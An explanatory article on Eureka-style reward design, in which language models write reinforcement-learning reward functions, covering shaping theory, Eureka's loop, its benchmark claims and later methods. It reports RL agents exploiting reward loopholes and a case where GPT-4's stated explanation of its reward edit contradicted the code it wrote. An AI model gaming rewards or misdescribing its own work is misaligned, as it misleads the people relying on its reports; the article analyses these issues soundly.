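# Eureka-style reward design: language models that write reward functions for reinforcement learning in simulation

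## Reward functions, training in simulation and the reward design problem

In Eureka-style reward design, a large language model writes the reward function for training a robot controller, which is the code that scores the controller at each step of training. Reinforcement learning then trains the controller in a simulator using that code. The language model receives the results as text and revises the code. The method is named after *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to passing objects between two robot hands. Other groups have since applied the method to real robots and to code other than reward functions.

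Eureka-style reward design exists because reward functions are hard to write. Most people who write them guess at a function, train with it, look at the result and guess again. The language model does much of this work.

### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. At each time step the robot is in some state (the angles and speeds of its joints, the position of the object it is handling). It takes an action, such as a torque for each motor; the physics produce the next state, and the reward function returns a number. The policy is the trained controller, usually a neural network, which maps what the robot observes to an action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the rewards of an episode add up to its return:

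$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Because the return is a sum over steps, a reward that looks sensible at each step can still favour odd behaviour overall.

Eureka and many of its successors use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates which actions led to better results than the policy usually gets from the same state, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. It also limits how far one update can move the policy from the version that collected the data.

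Training a policy takes many steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 benchmark paper, gives an example in which a separate policy is trained for one million steps on each of eight candidate reward functions. A single robot acting 50 times a second would need about five and a half hours for one candidate and nearly two days for all eight. GPU simulators such as NVIDIA's IsaacGym run thousands of copies of the robot in parallel on a graphics card. With 4,096 copies, a million steps is about five seconds of simulated time for each copy, though the computer takes longer because it also has to update the network. Ma and colleagues put the gain in learning speed at up to three orders of magnitude. This makes it practical to train a policy just to test a reward function, then discard the policy.

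### Sparse and shaped rewards

The most direct reward for a task, called a sparse reward, is given only on success. A shaped reward also gives the agent credit for progress, such as getting closer to the target.

Suppose a gripper sits on a rail, 5 cm from a target. At each step it can move 1 cm in either direction or stay put, and the episode ends on arrival or after 20 steps. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), three behaviours earn these returns under three reward functions:

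| Behaviour | Sparse: +1 on arrival | Distance: minus the remaining cm, at every step | Progress: +1 for each cm gained, +1 on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target | 1 | −10 | 6 |
| Stays put | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Rocks one step forward, one step back | 0 | −90 | 10 |

The sparse reward ranks the behaviours correctly and would probably be enough for a target this close. But if the target were 20 cm away, only one of the $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) possible action sequences would reach it in time. Until the robot tried that sequence, every episode would return 0 and the algorithm would have nothing to learn from. The distance reward would give −19 or −21 after the first move, so the robot could learn from its first step.

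The progress reward is just as easy to learn from, but it gives a higher return for rocking on the spot than for reaching the target. The distance reward can also favor the wrong behavior. If the episode also ended whenever the gripper tripped a safety switch, tripping it on the first step would return −5, which is better than the −10 for reaching the target.

Randløv and Alstrøm reported a case of such a loophole in 1998, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

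### Which hints are harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a hint must take if it is never to change the best behaviour. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state. Then add the discounted difference in potential to the original reward $R$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$:

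$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A policy is optimal for $R'$ if and only if it is optimal for $R$. To prove this, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected return available under $R$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. By the Bellman equation, $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the best value available from the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for $R'$, with solution $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a given state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

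In the rail example, $\Phi$ can be minus the distance to the target, with the end of an episode, whatever its cause, counted as a state where $\Phi = 0$. The gripper then gains 1 for each centimetre it moves forward and loses 1 for each centimetre it moves back, so the gains and losses from rocking cancel out. Adding this hint to the sparse reward raises the return of every behaviour by 5, to 6, 5 and 5, which keeps the behaviours in the same order as in the sparse column.

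The theorem also gives some guidance on choosing $\Phi$. The ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state, and Klassen points out that it would make learning easy. Designers don't have that function in advance, because finding it is most of the problem, so they approximate it, typically with a distance or a count of completed subgoals.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so without more knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. Free-form reward code need not meet this condition. For example, GPT-4 wrote a reward function for turning an object in a robot hand that adds 0.5 times a rotation term to 0.3 times a fingertip-distance term and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty on spinning speed. The hand collects these terms at every step, even while it stays in one position, and they need not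 cancel when it returns to where it started. Such code can therefore change which behaviour is optimal. It may not, and the change is often harmless, but the theorem can't be used to determine either.

Human designers mostly work without the guarantee too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler, direct shaping. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports on 19 papers about autonomous driving, 13 of which shaped their rewards. He and his colleagues examined eight of the 13 in full, and none used a recognised safe method. They also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the car that crashes the higher return.

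### The reward design problem

If any hint may distort the task, the designer needs some way to judge a reward function other than by reading it. The formal version of the problem, which Ma and colleagues take from Singh and colleagues (2010), judges it by the policy it produces. The problem has four parts:

- a world model $M = (S, A, T)$, made up of the states, the actions and the transition function that determines the next state;
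- a space $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions;
- a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns the policy $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ trained on it in $M$;
- a fitness function $F$, which gives any finished policy a single score.

The designer has to find

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

In a Eureka-style system, all four parts of the reward design problem are code, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the language model can write. The model is also given a description of the task in words.

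The formula does not require $R$ to resemble $F$. Singh and colleagues used a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty that shows how much the two can differ. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The fitness of a policy is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward based directly on this fitness would be 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, 1.0 when it is only thirsty, and 0.5 when it is neither. The slightly smaller penalty for being only hungry encourages the agent to drink, which it must do before it can eat.

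The formula also contains the learning algorithm, so the best reward function can depend on which algorithm is used. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One reward function led to an average cumulative score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. These results come from a single toy world, and results with PPO and A2C agreed somewhat. Still, a good reward function is good for a particular learner with particular settings, and a search that tests every candidate with one learner will tune the reward to that learner.

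### Two loops, and what the fitness score can do in each

Solving the problem takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed reward function. In the outer loop, a designer, human or machine, proposes one or more candidate reward functions, runs the inner loop on each, scores the resulting policies with $F$, and uses the results to propose better candidates. Each step of the outer loop requires at least one complete run of the inner loop, so fast simulators are very important.

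The training runs are hard to avoid, because code that looks reasonable can fail completely. In the benchmark paper's example, a language model wrote eight reward functions in one round for a button-pressing task. All eight passed the check for coding errors, but after training, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.

$F$ was enough for the outer loop there because it separated a policy that works from one that does not. Training directly on $F$ instead of a generated reward is often hard, because for many tasks $F$ is sparse, as in the rail example. In the two-handed tasks on which Ma and colleagues tested Eureka, it is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such a score can be used to compare finished policies as long as some of them succeed, but training from scratch requires differences among policies that all fail, and these all score 0. The formal problem also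 allows the designer only to submit a policy and read off its score, so $F$ may not provide a reward for individual steps.

Even for the outer loop, a score alone provides little feedback. A success rate of 0% could mean that the distance term was too weak, that a torque penalty kept the robot from moving, or that the robot learned to reach the object but never to grasp it. Ma and colleagues describe this as a lack of credit assignment, so they give the language model a record of each reward component during training along with the score.

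Someone also has to choose $F$ to represent what people want. A policy can score high on the written reward or on $F$ while failing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. Maximising $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$ does not prevent this if $F$ is a poor measure of the intended task.

### How people designed rewards before Eureka

For most of the field's history, a person has run the outer loop by hand. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal, but the questionnaire asked about sub-optimal behaviour after training, and four of the 24 had seen none, which leaves 83%. The exact percentages matter little in a sample this small. Seven respondents had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward and had rewritten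 the function to close it.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 participants an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could, choosing the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. The word "expert" slightly overstates the group's experience, since 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, but all had done research with reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth. Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

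The usual mistake was to treat the reward as a ranking of situations. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best (1.0), being hungry and thirsty is worst (−1.0), and thirst is worse than hunger, and so gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. The ranking is sensible, but the agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, so the optimal policy is to drink forever. An agent that keeps drinking at the water collects 0.3 at almost every step, while a trip to the food risks the penalties for thirst. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating.

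The idea of automating the outer loop is older than language models. By 2010 researchers had applied genetic programming to Hungry Thirsty. A genetic programming system keeps a population of small programs, each of which computes a reward from the agent's situation. It trains an agent on each program, measures the agents' fitness across a range of environments, and builds the next generation by recombining and randomly altering the programs that did best. This is the nested search of the formal problem. But random edits take no account of the task or what the variables mean, so the system has to train agents on reward programs that a person would reject at a glance.

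Language models made informed proposals possible. Language to Rewards, by Yu and colleagues (2023), works in two stages, as Ma and colleagues describe it. The first stage prompts a language model to fill in a template that describes the robot's motion in words. The second prompts a model to turn that description into code, which may only call reward primitives that a person has already written and set their parameters. A primitive might reward the robot for holding its body at a given height. The fixed set of primitives keeps the model from writing arbitrary code, but it also limits the space $\mathcal{R}$ to combinations of existing terms, so a person must write any new term that a task needs.

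Text2Reward (Xie and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction. The language model is given the goal in words and a compact Python description of the environment, and it can write the shaped reward function in any form. A person can watch the trained policy and type a comment on what went wrong, and the model then revises the code. The range of possible rewards is about as wide as in Eureka, but Text2Reward still relies on a person watching the robot to judge what to fix, whereas Eureka relies on a fitness score and a record of the training run.

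## Eureka: how the loop works and what its experiments showed

Ma and colleagues published Eureka in October 2023. For each task the system needs a description in words, the environment's source code, a fitness function $F$ and a language model, which in the main experiments was GPT-4. The outer loop then runs as follows:

1. Send GPT-4 the task description and part of the environment code, and ask for a reward function in Python.
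2. Sample 16 replies independently.
3. Train one policy with PPO on every program that runs, and measure $F$ as training proceeds.
4. Pick the program whose policy reached the highest $F$.
5. Turn the record of its training into text (the reward reflection).
6. Put the program and its reflection in the prompt, ask for a better reward function, and go back to step 2.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the best program from any round. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times from scratch for each task, and in most experiments they report the best of the five. With 5 rounds of 16 programs, a search involves up to 80 training runs. That is up to 400 per task and 11,600 for all 29 tasks, minus the programs that crashed. A search of 80 runs took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards.

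### The prompt and the first batch

The opening prompt gives GPT-4 the role of a reward engineer and some rules for the code, but no advice about the particular task. The reward function must return the total reward and a list of its components, so that Eureka can log each one separately. It may use only variables that exist in the environment. If it passes a component through a function such as an exponential, it must also define a "temperature", a number that sets how sharply the component responds.

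GPT-4 learns which variables it can use from the environment code. A script extracts the part of the source that computes the robot's observations, which for a humanoid includes the position and speed of the torso, the joint angles and the motor forces. GPT-4 does not see the reference reward. Using only an excerpt saves money and fits the code into GPT-4's limited context. In the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues say they use code because language models learn from a great deal of it, and because the source usually shows what each variable means and which ones a reward could use.

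Where possible, the task description comes from the benchmark, and some of these descriptions are poor. In the description of DoorCloseInward, the goal is for "a closed door to be opened". Its fitness function $F$ gives 1 when a distance between door handles is below 0.5, while DoorOpenInward uses the opposite test. A reward program that followed the description would train a policy that $F$ scores at 0. Eureka optimises $F$ even when the description contradicts it, so the search would drop that program as soon as another candidate closed the door.

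Many first attempts fail to run. Sampling in batches deals with this cheaply. Suppose that only 20% of GPT-4's programs run. The chance that all 16 in a batch fail is

$$0.8^{16} \approx 0.028$$

or about 3%. With four samples it would be 41%. The calculation treats the samples as independent, which they are once the prompt is fixed, but a confusing piece of environment code can lower the chance for the whole batch. If only 5% of programs ran, a batch of 16 would fail 44% of the time. Ma and colleagues report that in every environment they tried, the first batch contained at least one program that ran.

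### Ranking and reward reflection

Each candidate gets a single PPO run, so luck affects the ranking. If 16 equally good reward programs differed only through normally distributed training noise, the best would on average score about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The search does not correct for this, but for the final comparison Ma and colleagues train five new policies on the winning reward and exclude the score from its original run.

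Eureka always continues the search from the best program of the latest round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. It keeps the earlier program as a possible final output. GPT-4's prompt contains only the original instructions, the latest round's best program and the reflection on that program, so a mistake from round two can recur in round four.

The reflection is mostly lists of numbers. At regular intervals during training, Eureka records the average value of each reward component, the fitness score and the episode length, and adds the maximum, mean and minimum of each. General advice for GPT-4 follows the numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. It should rescale, rewrite or remove any component that hardly changes, because reinforcement learning is failing to optimise it, and bring any component that is much larger than the others into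 a proper range.

One log from a running humanoid shows how this can work. The reward had two components, $e^{v}$ for forward speed $v$ and $e^{h}$ for torso height $h$. During training the speed component climbed from 1 to about 200, while the height component stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 replied that the height component had little effect and changed the two components to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$. At a speed of 5 metres per second and a height of 1.2 metres, an extra centimetre per second had added about 45 times as much reward as an extra centimetre of height. The change flattened both components, but it flattened the speed component far more, so the ratio fell to about five. In the same revision, GPT-4 added a penalty on large actions, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Because the changes were made together, the log doesn't show how much each contributed.

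The advice can also mislead. In a log from a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, the only reward component stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 after the first record. The fitness score, which counts consecutive successes, climbed from 0 to about 9, even though the rule about components that hardly change would imply that reinforcement learning was failing. The environment sets a new target after every success, so a hand that succeeds often spends much of its time far from the next target, and the average reward may not rise. GPT-4 called the component "mostly adequate" and kept it.

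In Eureka, the reward program in the prompt improves over the rounds, but GPT-4's weights never change. NVIDIA, where several of the researchers worked, described the result in its announcement as a "self-improving" AI, though.

### A reward function worked through with numbers

To illustrate the edits GPT-4 makes, Ma and colleagues print a reward for the object-turning task with later changes marked on it. As printed, the first version is

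$$R_{\text{first}} = e^{-20\,d_{\text{rot}}} + d_{\text{tip}}$$

where $d_{\text{rot}}$ measures how far the object's orientation is from the target and $d_{\text{tip}}$ is the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip. After the changes it is

$$R_{\text{revised}} = 0.5\,e^{-30\,d_{\text{rot}}} + 0.3\,e^{-10\,d_{\text{tip}}} - 0.2\,p(\omega)$$

The new term $p(\omega)$ penalizes the object's spinning speed $\omega$, in radians per second. It is 0 up to a speed of 0.5 and $e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$ above that. The revision changes a constant from 20 to 30, changes the form of the distance term and adds a component, which are the three kinds of edit the illustration is meant to show.

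Take an object that is 30° from its target:

| Nearest fingertip | Spinning speed | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 10 cm | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 2 cm | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 2 cm | 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

In the first version, moving the nearest fingertip away from the object raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.81. The code adds the distance when it should reward closeness. The revision fixes this, since $e^{-10\,d_{\text{tip}}}$ shrinks as the fingers move away. (The code also limits this term to values between 0 and 1, which does nothing, because the term can never leave that range.)

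The spinning penalty has the same kind of fault, which remains in the final code. The penalty should grow with speed, but it jumps to almost its full value just above 0.5 and then fades. The policy loses 0.12 per step when the object spins at 0.6 but only about 0.0001 when the object spins at 2.0. The policy can therefore avoid the penalty by turning the object very slowly or by turning it fast.

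The rotation term has another problem, which neither version solves. The simulator describes an orientation with a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and each orientation has two quaternions with opposite signs. The code computes $d_{\text{rot}}$ from the product of the object's quaternion and the target's. When the object is in exactly the right orientation, $d_{\text{rot}}$ is 0 and the term is at its maximum if the two quaternions have the same sign, but $d_{\text{rot}}$ is 1 and the term is practically zero if they have opposite signs.

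These faults need not ruin the policy. The log of the object-turning task contains the same inverted penalty, with a threshold of 5 instead of 0.5. GPT-4 added it to "reinforce stable spinning behavior", and the fitness score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The penalty is almost zero at high speed, so it can hardly have discouraged fast spinning. It may have helped by penalizing moderate speeds, since a hand that turns the object faster can reach more targets. The rise may instead be luck, because each score comes from one training run and the second is the best of a batch. Eureka keeps code that raises $F$, and has no step that checks whether a reward component does what GPT-4 intended.

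### The benchmark and the scoring

The 29 tasks involve ten different robots. Nine tasks come from IsaacGym and range from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid. The other 20 come from the Bidexterous Manipulation benchmark, in which a pair of simulated hands does things like catch objects, open bottles or lift a pot. Both benchmarks were released around or after GPT-4's knowledge cut-off in September 2021, so its training data probably contained little about these versions of the tasks. Material on similar tasks was certainly available by then, since balancing poles and running humanoids have long been standard tasks in the field.

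The fitness functions differ a good deal between tasks:

| Task | $F$ |
|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | How long the pole stays up |
| Quadcopter | Minus the distance to the target position |
| Humanoid | Forward progress per step |
| Hand turning an object | Number of consecutive successes |
| Arm opening a cabinet | 1 if it opens past a set point, otherwise 0 |
| Two hands catching an object | 1 if the object is within 0.03 of its goal, otherwise 0 |

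PushBlock is the only two-handed task with a value between 0 and 1. It gives half credit when the left block reaches its goal and the right one does not.

Ma and colleagues compare Eureka's rewards with reference rewards written by the researchers who built the benchmarks. They also train policies directly on $F$, which they call "Sparse". They use the same PPO implementation for every reward, with settings that had been tuned to work well with the reference rewards. This handicaps Eureka, because how well a reward works can depend heavily on the learner. For each final reward, they train five policies, save ten checkpoints at fixed intervals in each run, take each run's highest fitness score among those checkpoints, and average the five results.

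Taking the best checkpoint probably has the opposite effect. If one policy scores 0.5 at every checkpoint and another swings evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, their averages are equal, but their best checkpoints score 0.5 and 0.7. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka's training curves were on average less smooth than those of the human rewards, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the PPO settings. The published averages don't show which of the two effects is larger.

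To compare tasks with different units, they use a human-normalised score:

$$\frac{F_{\text{Eureka}} - F_{\text{Sparse}}}{|F_{\text{Human}} - F_{\text{Sparse}}|}$$

Suppose training on $F$ itself (Sparse) gives 2, the human reward gives 6 and Eureka's reward gives 8. The score is then (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, meaning Eureka's gain over Sparse is 50% larger than the human reward's. The measure is unstable when the human reward barely improves on Sparse. If the human reward had given 2.5, the same Eureka policy would score 12.

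Something like this happened on the cabinet task, where one of Eureka's rewards scored 11.98. Because $F$ cannot exceed 1 on that task, the human reward's $F$ must have been within about 0.08 of Sparse's. Ma and colleagues therefore limited every score to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging over all 29 tasks.

### What the headline figures count

According to the abstract, Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks", with an average normalised improvement of 52%. On the project page, Ma and colleagues write that Eureka can generate "super human-level reward functions".

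In the body of the paper, Ma and colleagues write more carefully that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. Eureka's best reward at least matched the human one on 24 of the 29 tasks, or 83%, and fell short on five, so the headline figure counts ties as wins. Ties are likely on the easy tasks, because a policy that balances a pole for the whole episode can't do any better.

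A minority of tasks could produce the 52% average improvement. Scores are limited to 3, so a task at the limit counts as a 200% improvement and adds about 7 percentage points to the average. If eight tasks reached the limit and Eureka exactly equaled the human rewards on the other 21, the average would be 55%. The limit keeps one extreme score from dominating, but the average is still a poor guide to the improvement on a typical task.

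Ma and colleagues also report confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks, which support an advantage over the human rewards. The intervals are based on 100 training runs, five for each of the 20 final rewards, and reflect how much scores vary between training runs. Because each final reward is already the best of five searches, the intervals don't reflect variation between searches, and someone who ran Eureka only once should expect a lower score.

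A more basic qualification is that Eureka chose its rewards by $F$ and was then tested on $F$. The five new training runs remove the luck of a single run, but they don't test whether a reward suits $F$ better than it suits the task. The humanoid's $F$ measures only forward progress, and when a person's written comments replaced the automatic reflection, most viewers preferred the resulting gait although it was a little slower. Ma and colleagues ran no such search on the reference rewards, so the comparison measures what 400 training runs with direct access to $F$ can add. That result is much more useful to someone who has a good $F$ than to someone who doesn't.

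Nearly all the evidence comes from one simulator and one learning algorithm. As a check, Ma and colleagues ran Eureka on a humanoid in another simulator, MuJoCo. The environment code there looks quite different because it gives the state as one array of 376 numbers, with a comment explaining each entry. They changed only one formatting tip in the prompts. Eureka's reward led to a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official reward.

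### The comparison with Language to Rewards

Language to Rewards, the earlier system that fills in templates and calls ready-made reward primitives, performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with many joints. The number of attempts does not fully explain the gap, because Eureka was already ahead after its first round of 16 reward functions, the same number that each Language to Rewards search produced.

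One reward from the humanoid task suggests why. It makes three calls, which set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and an angle to the target of 0. The speed primitive penalises any difference from the chosen speed, so running at 5 earns the robot 1.4 points less than running at 3.6. But the task is to run as fast as possible, and none of the available primitives can express that goal. The reward got a human-normalised score of 0.0, no better than training on $F$ directly.

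On a task where one hand holds a kettle and the other a bucket, Language to Rewards produced a list of six distances to minimise and succeeded 7% of the time. The human reward for that task is free-form code that applies the pouring term only once both hands have a grip, a condition the list of distances cannot express.

Ma and colleagues wrote the templates and primitives for Language to Rewards themselves, and they admit that this makes a fair comparison difficult. They modelled the primitives on the components of the human rewards, which helped the method, but they weighted every component equally, so any balance the human designers had found was lost. Yu and colleagues had built Language to Rewards for many tasks in one environment, whereas this benchmark has many environments. The results support the narrower point that free-form code can express rewards that this set of primitives could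 not.

### Which parts of the loop mattered

A second batch of programs that builds on the best of the first improves Eureka's results more than doubling the first batch does. To test whether Eureka works simply because it tries many programs, Ma and colleagues sampled 32 first attempts with no revision and compared the best of them with Eureka after two rounds, which also makes 32 programs. Eureka did better on both benchmarks.

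They conclude from this that the evolutionary search is "indispensable", a stronger claim than the experiment supports. They did not compare the search with the best of 80 first attempts, which is the budget of one full search, or with the best of 400. The best result keeps improving as the sample grows, though ever more slowly, and the published curves don't show how much of Eureka's lead would remain. Later groups retested Eureka against other search methods on equal budgets.

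In another experiment, Ma and colleagues removed the reward components from the reflection, so GPT-4 received only the fitness scores recorded during training. The average normalised score on the nine IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was greater on tasks with more joints, where a reward has more parts that can go wrong. For this experiment they averaged over the five searches instead of taking the best, which is appropriate because a method that usually fails can still do well in one search out of five.

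Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but Eureka still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most IsaacGym tasks. Even a much weaker model could write usable rewards when the simulator tested every candidate, so the benchmark scores are a poor measure of how well a model understands reward design.

### Rewards unlike the human ones

Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was repeating rewards from its training data. They computed Eureka's reward and the human-written reward for every step of a training run, then measured the correlation between the two. Most correlations on the IsaacGym tasks were weak, they fell as the tasks got harder, and a few were negative. Copies with new variable names would have had correlations near 1, so Eureka was not just copying the human-written rewards and renaming the variables.

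Ma and colleagues suggest that human-written rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different and better ones. They also write that the negatively correlated rewards may contain new, counterintuitive design principles. The code in the two examples they print is also consistent with a simpler explanation.

One is the cabinet reward that scored 11.98, whose correlation with the human reward is −0.30. It has two components for bringing the gripper to the handle, each at most 1, and a component $e^{20x}$ for opening the cabinet by $x$. The opening component rises from 1 when the cabinet is closed to about 2,440 at the success threshold for $F$, so it dominates the reward once the cabinet starts to open. This goes against the prompt's advice to keep components in similar ranges, but the reward trained a much better policy than the human reward did.

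A curve this steep weakens the correlation between two rewards even when they rank outcomes in the same order. For openings of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation between $x$ and $e^{20x}$ is 0.78, although both rank the openings identically. The curve's shape alone doesn't produce a negative correlation, but it probably explains some of the "novelty" in the weak correlations.

The other example turns an object in a robot hand. It has a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45. Its rotation component is $e^{-0.5m}$, where $m$ is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, and $q$ is the product of the object's quaternion and the target's. A comment in the code states that this keeps the value between 0 and 1. It doesn't, because $q$ can be negative:

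| Object's orientation | $q$ | Rotation component |
|---|---|---|
| On target, same sign | 1 | 1.00 |
| 120° off | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 180° off | 0 | 1.00 |
| On target, opposite sign | −1 | 1.65 |

The component gives an object in the worst possible orientation the same reward as one in exactly the right orientation. But it also rises from $q = 0.5$ to $q = -1$, which is the correct orientation, so the hand can learn the task by following that slope. This looks more like an error that happened to leave a usable signal than a new principle, and the search kept it because the score was good.

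Such examples also weaken the claim that people can easily inspect generated rewards. For the PushBlock task, Ma and colleagues print the human reward, which is cluttered with disabled lines from earlier attempts, next to Eureka's, which is short and much easier to read. But Eureka's reward measures the distance from a single object to both goals, whereas the task has two blocks, each with its own goal.

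### Starting from a human reward

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward function. It uses that function in place of the first round's winner, trains a policy on it, and gives GPT-4 the code and the reflection as usual. Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks, chosen so that the human rewards ranged from worse than Eureka's to better. The combination beat both the human reward and Eureka alone on every task. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

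The kettle task fits that explanation. Let $r$ and $l$ be the summed distances from the five fingertips of the right and left hand to their handles, and let $d$ be the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket. The human reward is

$$R = 1 + u - r - l$$

where the pouring term $u$ is $0.5 - 2d$ when $r$ and $l$ are both below 0.7, and 0 otherwise. All the right quantities are there. But when the spout is more than 0.25 from the bucket, $u$ is negative. At a distance of 0.4, a robot that has just got hold of both objects sees $u$ drop from 0 to −0.3, so the reward discourages the very grip that pouring requires. In the log, the left hand's distance mostly stays above 0.7, and the policy almost never succeeds.

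GPT-4 replied that the pouring term was too small. It changed the term to $1 - 2d$, multiplied it by 5 and compressed the two hand distances into a narrow range. At the same distance of 0.4, gripping both objects now adds 1 point. The success rate was 0.91, compared with 0.11 for the human reward.

In a second example, two hands throw and catch an object, and GPT-4's explanation does not match its code. The human reward was

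$$e^{-10d - 0.2\theta}$$

for a distance $d$ and a rotation error $\theta$. The reflection contained a rotation error that barely moved during training. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part alone. The code it returned computes

$$e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$$

which halves the weight on rotation and raises the weight on distance. The success rate nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.64. That makes sense, because $F$ for this task checks only whether the object is close to its goal and ignores how it is turned. The edit worked by doing roughly the opposite of what GPT-4 had announced. Anyone who uses such a system to learn why a reward works should check the code and not rely on the explanation beside it.

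### Pen spinning

The best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. The hand has to turn the pen through a repeating pattern for as many cycles as it can. Ma and colleagues created the task by replacing the cube in IsaacGym's cube-turning environment with a pen, leaving the physics settings unchanged.

Training followed a curriculum of two stages. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and PPO trained a policy on it. In the second stage, training continued from that policy with the same reward function, but the targets were now a fixed sequence of orientations that together make up a spin. Whenever the pen reached one target, the next replaced it, and reaching them all in a row counted as one cycle.

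The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the policy from the first stage alone nor one trained from scratch on the spinning sequence could complete a single cycle. Other policies learned to spin the pen around different axes.

Ma and colleagues present pen spinning as a task that manual reward engineering had not been able to solve. Theirs was the first demonstration of its kind on this simulated hand. Eureka wrote the reward function, while the researchers devised the two-stage plan and the sequence of orientations. All three policies in the comparison used Eureka's reward, so the experiment shows that the curriculum was necessary, but not whether a good human-written reward would have worked with the same curriculum.

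## Later search methods compared on equal budgets

After each round, Eureka keeps only the best program and its training record for the next. The records of the other 15 candidates go unused, although most took a full training run to produce. Later groups changed the outer loop to keep more of this information or to need fewer runs, and most reported large gains over Eureka in their own experiments. In October 2026, a benchmark ran six methods, including Eureka, with the same language model and nearly the same budget. Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

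### Populations, and a loop with one candidate

REvolve (Hazra and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of reward programs divided into groups called islands. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, REvolve picks parents from one island, favouring those with high fitness. The language model then alters one parent (mutation) or combines several (crossover). The new program joins the island only if its fitness is at least the island's average. Because the islands evolve separately, one early success can't take over the whole population.

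Hazra and colleagues designed REvolve for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. People watch pairs of videos and choose the better one, and their choices give each policy an Elo rating, as in chess. A policy rated $E_A$ should win against one rated $E_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. People's written criticisms go into the prompt. REvolve also has an automated variant, which replaces the human preferences with the benchmark's score. All the comparisons below use this variant, so they don't test the human preferences.

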